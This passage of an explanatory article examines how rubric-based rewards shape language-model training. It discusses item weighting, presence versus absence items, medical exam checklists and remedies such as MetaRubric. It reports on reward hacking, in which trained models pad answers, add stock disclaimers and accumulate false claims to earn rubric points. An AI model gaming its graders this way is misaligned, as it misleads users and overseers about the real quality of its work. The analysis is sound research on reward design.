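The method gives more credit for meeting harder items. If the first item had average difficulty and the second had a difficulty of +2, a letter that met only the hard item would get 0.62, and a letter that met only the average one would get 0.43. The extra credit is fair if the hard item takes skill. But some items are hard because they require something that nobody asked for, like the software libraries in the model-written rubric for the database task, and responses that happened to include it would score very high.

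It also assumes that all items reflect a single underlying quality. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. The tenant rubric might need at least two, because a letter can be accurate but cold, and a landlord who gave the rent twice as many points as courtesy has made the trade-off explicit.

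## Does the number of items favour content that can be listed?

The tenant rubric has one item for the reason behind the rise, worth 4 points. Suppose its author finds this too coarse and replaces it with four items worth 4 points each: the letter names the cost that has gone up, says by how much, says since when, and explains how this leads to a rise of 3%. The positive weights now add up to 44 instead of 32. Clarity and courtesy are still worth 8 points together, but their share has dropped from 25% to 18%, although the author didn't intend to give them less weight.

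The change can also reverse the ranking of two letters. Letter A gives every fact and all four parts of the reason, but it is cold and hard to follow. Letter B gives the same facts clearly and courteously, but the only part of the reason it mentions is that maintenance costs have gone up.

| Items for the reason | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| One item, 4 points | 24/32 = 0.75 | 32/32 = 1.00 |
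| Four items, 4 points each | 36/44 = 0.82 | 32/44 = 0.73 |
| Four items, 1 point each | 24/32 = 0.75 | 29/32 = 0.91 |

The simplest repair, shown in the last row, is to divide the original 4 points among the new items. An author who judges each item separately may not think of this, because "says since when costs have risen" looks about as useful as "gives a reason".

Facts are also easier to split than qualities. A rubric author can break a reason into four parts, or a piece of medical advice into thirty, but can ask whether a letter is courteous in only a limited number of ways before the items start to measure something else. Longer rubrics will therefore tend to give a smaller share to judgment items.

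### Why does adding material pay?

A model in training doesn't see the rubric, so it has to guess what might be on it. The value of adding one more sentence is roughly

expected gain = chance of meeting an item × its points − chance of committing a fault × its penalty

Suppose a model could add a sentence about a new boiler that the landlord never mentioned, with a 20% chance of meeting a 4-point item and a 50% chance of being false. If the rubric takes off 6 points for a false statement, the sentence changes the expected score by 0.8 − 3.0 = −2.2 points, and training discourages it. If no item penalises false statements, the sentence adds 0.8 points. Any sentence with some chance of meeting an item then raises the expected score, so the best strategy is to keep writing.

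The 2-point item for staying under 150 words barely changes this, because a letter that reaches the limit loses only those 2 points, however long it gets.

Results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that predicting what a rubric requires is a large part of the problem. When they showed their untrained 7-billion-parameter model the medical rubrics, its answers scored 0.75 with the reference judges. Without the rubrics, it scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge never brought it above 0.38. The model could already write most of the required content, but without the rubrics it often failed to predict what that content was. Training on the reward can teach it to cover more of what might be required.

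### Presence items and absence items

A *presence item* rewards a response for containing something, and an *absence item* rewards it for avoiding something. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort the 12,956 items in 500 of their rubrics. The table shows how much weight each kind had, and how often the model trained with the strong judge met it before and after training.

| What the item asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
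|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of several things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Any mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence items** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No breach of a named constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
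| **All absence items** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Scores on safety disclaimer items improved most. These items make up 8.4% of the weight but account for over a fifth of the rise in the total score. A stock sentence telling the reader to see a doctor will meet many of them, so their points are among the easiest to earn.

The 90.2% includes the style items, one of which is a judgment item that asks for "clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand", so it is not the share of checkable items. An author could just as well write that item as an absence item ("contains no jargon"). The share of items that ask for facts, 70.6%, is a better estimate of how much weight went to content that an author can list.

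HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence items and 22.5% on absence items, partly because its physicians could write items with negative points. Mahmoud and colleagues think the imbalance arises because a rubric author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading, padded or overconfident.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

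To see whether a higher rubric score meant a better answer, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The paper's own figures, which exclude ties, are 86.3% and 82.2%.

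Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
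| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Shan and Shao call this kind of behaviour "verbosity exploitation", meaning that a model tries to be complete by writing long answers with little substance.

Factual correctness probably fell because the answers made more claims. The judges scored answers by the number of false claims, with one or two errors scoring 5 and three or four scoring 3, so a longer answer will score lower even if the same share of its claims is wrong. As the model met more presence items on a prompt, its answers contained more claims and more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). The longer answer is still riskier for a patient who might act on any one of its claims.

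Under the instructions, the judges also had to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This standard is reasonable, but it puts the trained model at a disadvantage in the comparison. The judges are also models, so nobody knows whether doctors or patients would have agreed with them. Human experts in the study by Goel and colleagues preferred the trained model's plans, so training on rubrics doesn't always produce work that people like less.

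Mahmoud and colleagues say that their evidence that presence items caused the decline is only correlational. Across stages of training on the same prompt, meeting more presence items went with longer answers (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting more absence items did not. But any two things that rise during training will correlate, and the share of absence items met barely changed. A proper test, which they suggest as a next step, would train the same model on the same prompts with different balances of presence and absence items. They also had only one training run for each setting.

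The overall rating fell less after training with a stronger judge, but it still fell. On medical prompts, it dropped by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. On science prompts, it dropped by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Answers also grew less with the strong judge, reaching 2.8 times their original length in medicine, compared with 4.1 times with the weak judge. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

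On HealthBench, judging with and without the rubric gave closer results. With the rubric, judges preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, and without it they preferred the original on 57%, leaving out ties. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That balance can't explain the smaller fall in the ratings, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings never saw them. A likelier reason is that the trained model's answers to these prompts were shorter, averaging 3,444 characters.

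### Checklists and global ratings in medical exams

Medical examiners have chosen between similar methods for decades. In an *objective structured clinical examination*, a format that dates from 1979, students perform set clinical tasks, and the examiner may mark them with a checklist of steps or with a *global rating*, an overall judgment of how well the student did. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* states that checklists often miss the reason for a poor performance, such as a gap in reasoning, while global ratings can be subjective and biased.

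*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound skills, reports that earlier comparisons suggested global ratings by experts measure growing competence better than checklists do. One plausible reason is that experts skip steps. A doctor who recognises an illness after three questions doesn't need to ask the other ten, but loses checklist points for each one left out. A short answer that goes straight to the right advice loses points in the same way under a rubric with many presence items.

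*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* supports the doubts about checklists. Among 144 trainees, the checklist had poor reliability, and its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the global rating, while a scale of nine broad competencies correlated with the global rating at 0.85. If the same examiner filled in both the competency scale and the global rating, the 0.85 could partly reflect a single impression. Scores on a separate knowledge test, a more independent check, correlated at 0.27 with the global rating and 0.14 with the checklist. Both correlations are weak, and each has a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

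In the ultrasound study, by contrast, the checklist was more reliable than the global ratings, though both methods could tell more skilled physicians from less skilled ones among the 45 who took part. The paper suggests this is because its checklist used a five-point scale instead of yes or no. All the physicians also scanned the same healthy person under standard conditions, which leaves little room for the kind of judgment that a checklist might miss. The paper also notes that global ratings are quicker, so examiners could use the time saved to watch more cases, which raises reliability.

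These studies show that a checklist's usefulness depends on how its items are graded and how much the task varies, without establishing that one method is always better.

### Do longer rubrics train better models?

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of rubric size directly. They had an 8-billion-parameter model search for information about each training question and then write a rubric for it. They trained four versions of the model that differed only in rubric size, and gave every item equal weight. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks of research tasks and three knowledge exams. The first row averages the paper's scores for the model before this training.

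| Items per rubric | Research tasks | Knowledge exams |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| 5 to 8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15 to 25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25 to 30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40 to 50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

The shortest rubrics raised exam scores by 4 points but barely changed research scores. The longest added about 2 points on research tasks and almost nothing on exams. Mei and colleagues conclude that research tasks benefit from breadth and that reasoning benefits from a few focused items.

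The description of the research gains as steady is wrong, because the model trained with the second-shortest rubrics scored 3 points below the one trained with the shortest, and also below the untrained model. If one change in rubric length can lower the score that much for no clear reason, a 2-point gain could easily be noise. The exam result is more convincing, because the shortest rubrics beat all three longer sizes by about 3 points or more.

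According to the paper, the research benchmarks test whether a response covers many criteria that the question doesn't mention. A model that has learned to include everything will do well on them whether or not its reports are better to read.

One example in the paper shows the kind of detail a long rubric can reward. The question is whether artificial turf with recycled plastic microbeads causes permanent lung damage. GPT-5's rubric has eight sections. One gives credit for an adult's breathing rate, more for the ranges for adults and children, and still more for the volume of air breathed in a two-hour session. These details are easy to check, but a worried parent would probably want to know whether the children can play on the turf.

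Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, worked out when a list of items gives a better training signal than a single verdict on the whole response. Averaging the verdicts on K items cancels out some of the judge's errors, and if those errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). But a list also gives partial credit to responses that fail. Dash and colleagues used instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points", where a response that breaks any requirement fails and should ideally get no credit.

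They measured how often one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, made each kind of mistake. It wrongly passed 34% of failed responses when it gave a single verdict. When it marked items separately, it passed 28% of the unmet items and 87% of the met ones. A failed response that meets a share s of its items therefore gets an average score of 0.28 + 0.59s, and its expected squared error, compared with the ideal score of zero, is at most

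(0.28 + 0.59s)² + 1/(4K)

The single verdict's expected squared error is 0.34 for every failed response, while the list's depends on how much of the task the response completed.

| Items in the list | Meets a quarter | Meets half | Meets three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Adding items helps with responses that fail badly. For a response that meets three-quarters of its items, the list is worse than the single verdict however many items it has, because its error comes from partial credit rather than noise. The list does better on responses that meet every requirement, since the single verdict wrongly failed more than half of them.

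In training, lists helped only with the weaker judge. The model started at 73.9% on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it reached 84.2% using lists and 80.8% using single verdicts. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 85.0% using lists and 85.6% using single verdicts, practically a tie.

The quality of the list made a bigger difference. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, the model scored 82.4% with lists written by a strong model and 75.1% with lists it had written for itself. Dash and colleagues had told the list writers to leave out every question that wasn't essential, and most lists had five to eight items. They trained only one base model, on instructions that rules can check. A task such as writing a letter to a tenant has no strict pass mark, so it is harder to say when partial credit is a mistake.

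### Which remedies would help?

Adding absence items restores the second term of the expected gain, but an author can only name faults that come to mind. A general item such as "contains no false statement" covers the rest, but it penalizes a response only once. Suppose the item is worth 8 points and each added sentence has a 10% chance of being false. The first sentence lowers the expected score by 0.8 points. By the tenth, there is a 61% chance that the response already contains an error, so that sentence lowers the expected score by only 0.3 points. Adding a doubtful claim therefore lowers the expected score less in a long answer than in a short one. A penalty for each false claim would avoid this, but the judge would have to check every claim. An author also can't rely mainly on absence items, since a blank response would satisfy them all.

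An author could reserve a quarter of the score for clarity and courtesy, however many other items the rubric has. With the reason split into four 4-point items, letters A and B would both score 0.75. This is fairer to letter B than the plain sum, but B was well ahead before the split. The fixed share keeps tone from counting for less as the author adds factual items, but the rent still counts for less as the author adds items about the reason. Fixing the points for each topic would prevent both problems. Neither kind of share stops a model from earning points by adding material, and assigning each item to a category is not always easy.

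Items that letters tend to pass or fail together distort scores more than the same number of independent items. Suppose that half of all letters give a reason. The original 4-point item then adds 4 to the variance of the scores (4² × 0.25). Four independent items with the same points and pass rate add 16 in total. If every letter that meets one of the four also meets the others, the items act as a single 16-point item and add 64. Deleting exact duplicates, as Fu and colleagues do, won't catch this, because the four items are worded differently. Shan and Shao list a method called RRD that accounts for the correlation between items when setting weights.

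A length limit that sets the reward to zero when a response exceeds it, like the one Yu and colleagues apply, stops padding but can make the imbalance worse. A model that has to cut 30 words from a letter will cut the ones least likely to earn points, which may be an explanation or a kind remark that no item mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues capped responses at 2,000 tokens (word pieces). The trained model's average answer of 5,778 characters probably came to about 1,300 tokens, so the cap did little to restrain it. A useful limit would have to suit each prompt.

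*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) has the judge give each item three marks between 0 and 1, for whether the response satisfies the item, whether it contains the required content, and whether the response or other permitted evidence supports it. The item's score is the lowest of the three, which guards against a judge that gives credit for content that isn't there. When Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from responses that had earned credit, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

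Two further marks apply to the whole response and bear more directly on the problem of long lists. The first measures how well all the response's claims are supported, including claims that no item covers, and it caps the rubric score. The second, Q, is the lowest of three marks for relevance, coherence and concision, and it multiplies the reward by (1 + Q)/2. Suppose letter A, which scored 0.82, made up the figures in its reason and so gets 0.5 for support, and its lowest mark of the three is 0.4 for concision. Its reward is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. If letter B gets full marks for support and Q, it keeps its 0.73.

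Fan and Yoon tested part of this by training a 4-billion-parameter model without the coverage and support marks or the cap on unsupported claims. On the accuracy items of HealthBench's hard subset, the score fell from 13.02 to 11.80, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. On a benchmark about dental X-rays, it fell from 26.35 to 23.76. These losses are large relative to what the whole method gained, but each figure comes from a single training run. The test removed the marks and the cap together, so it can't separate their effects. Both versions kept the multiplier for concision, so the test didn't measure its effect on long answers.
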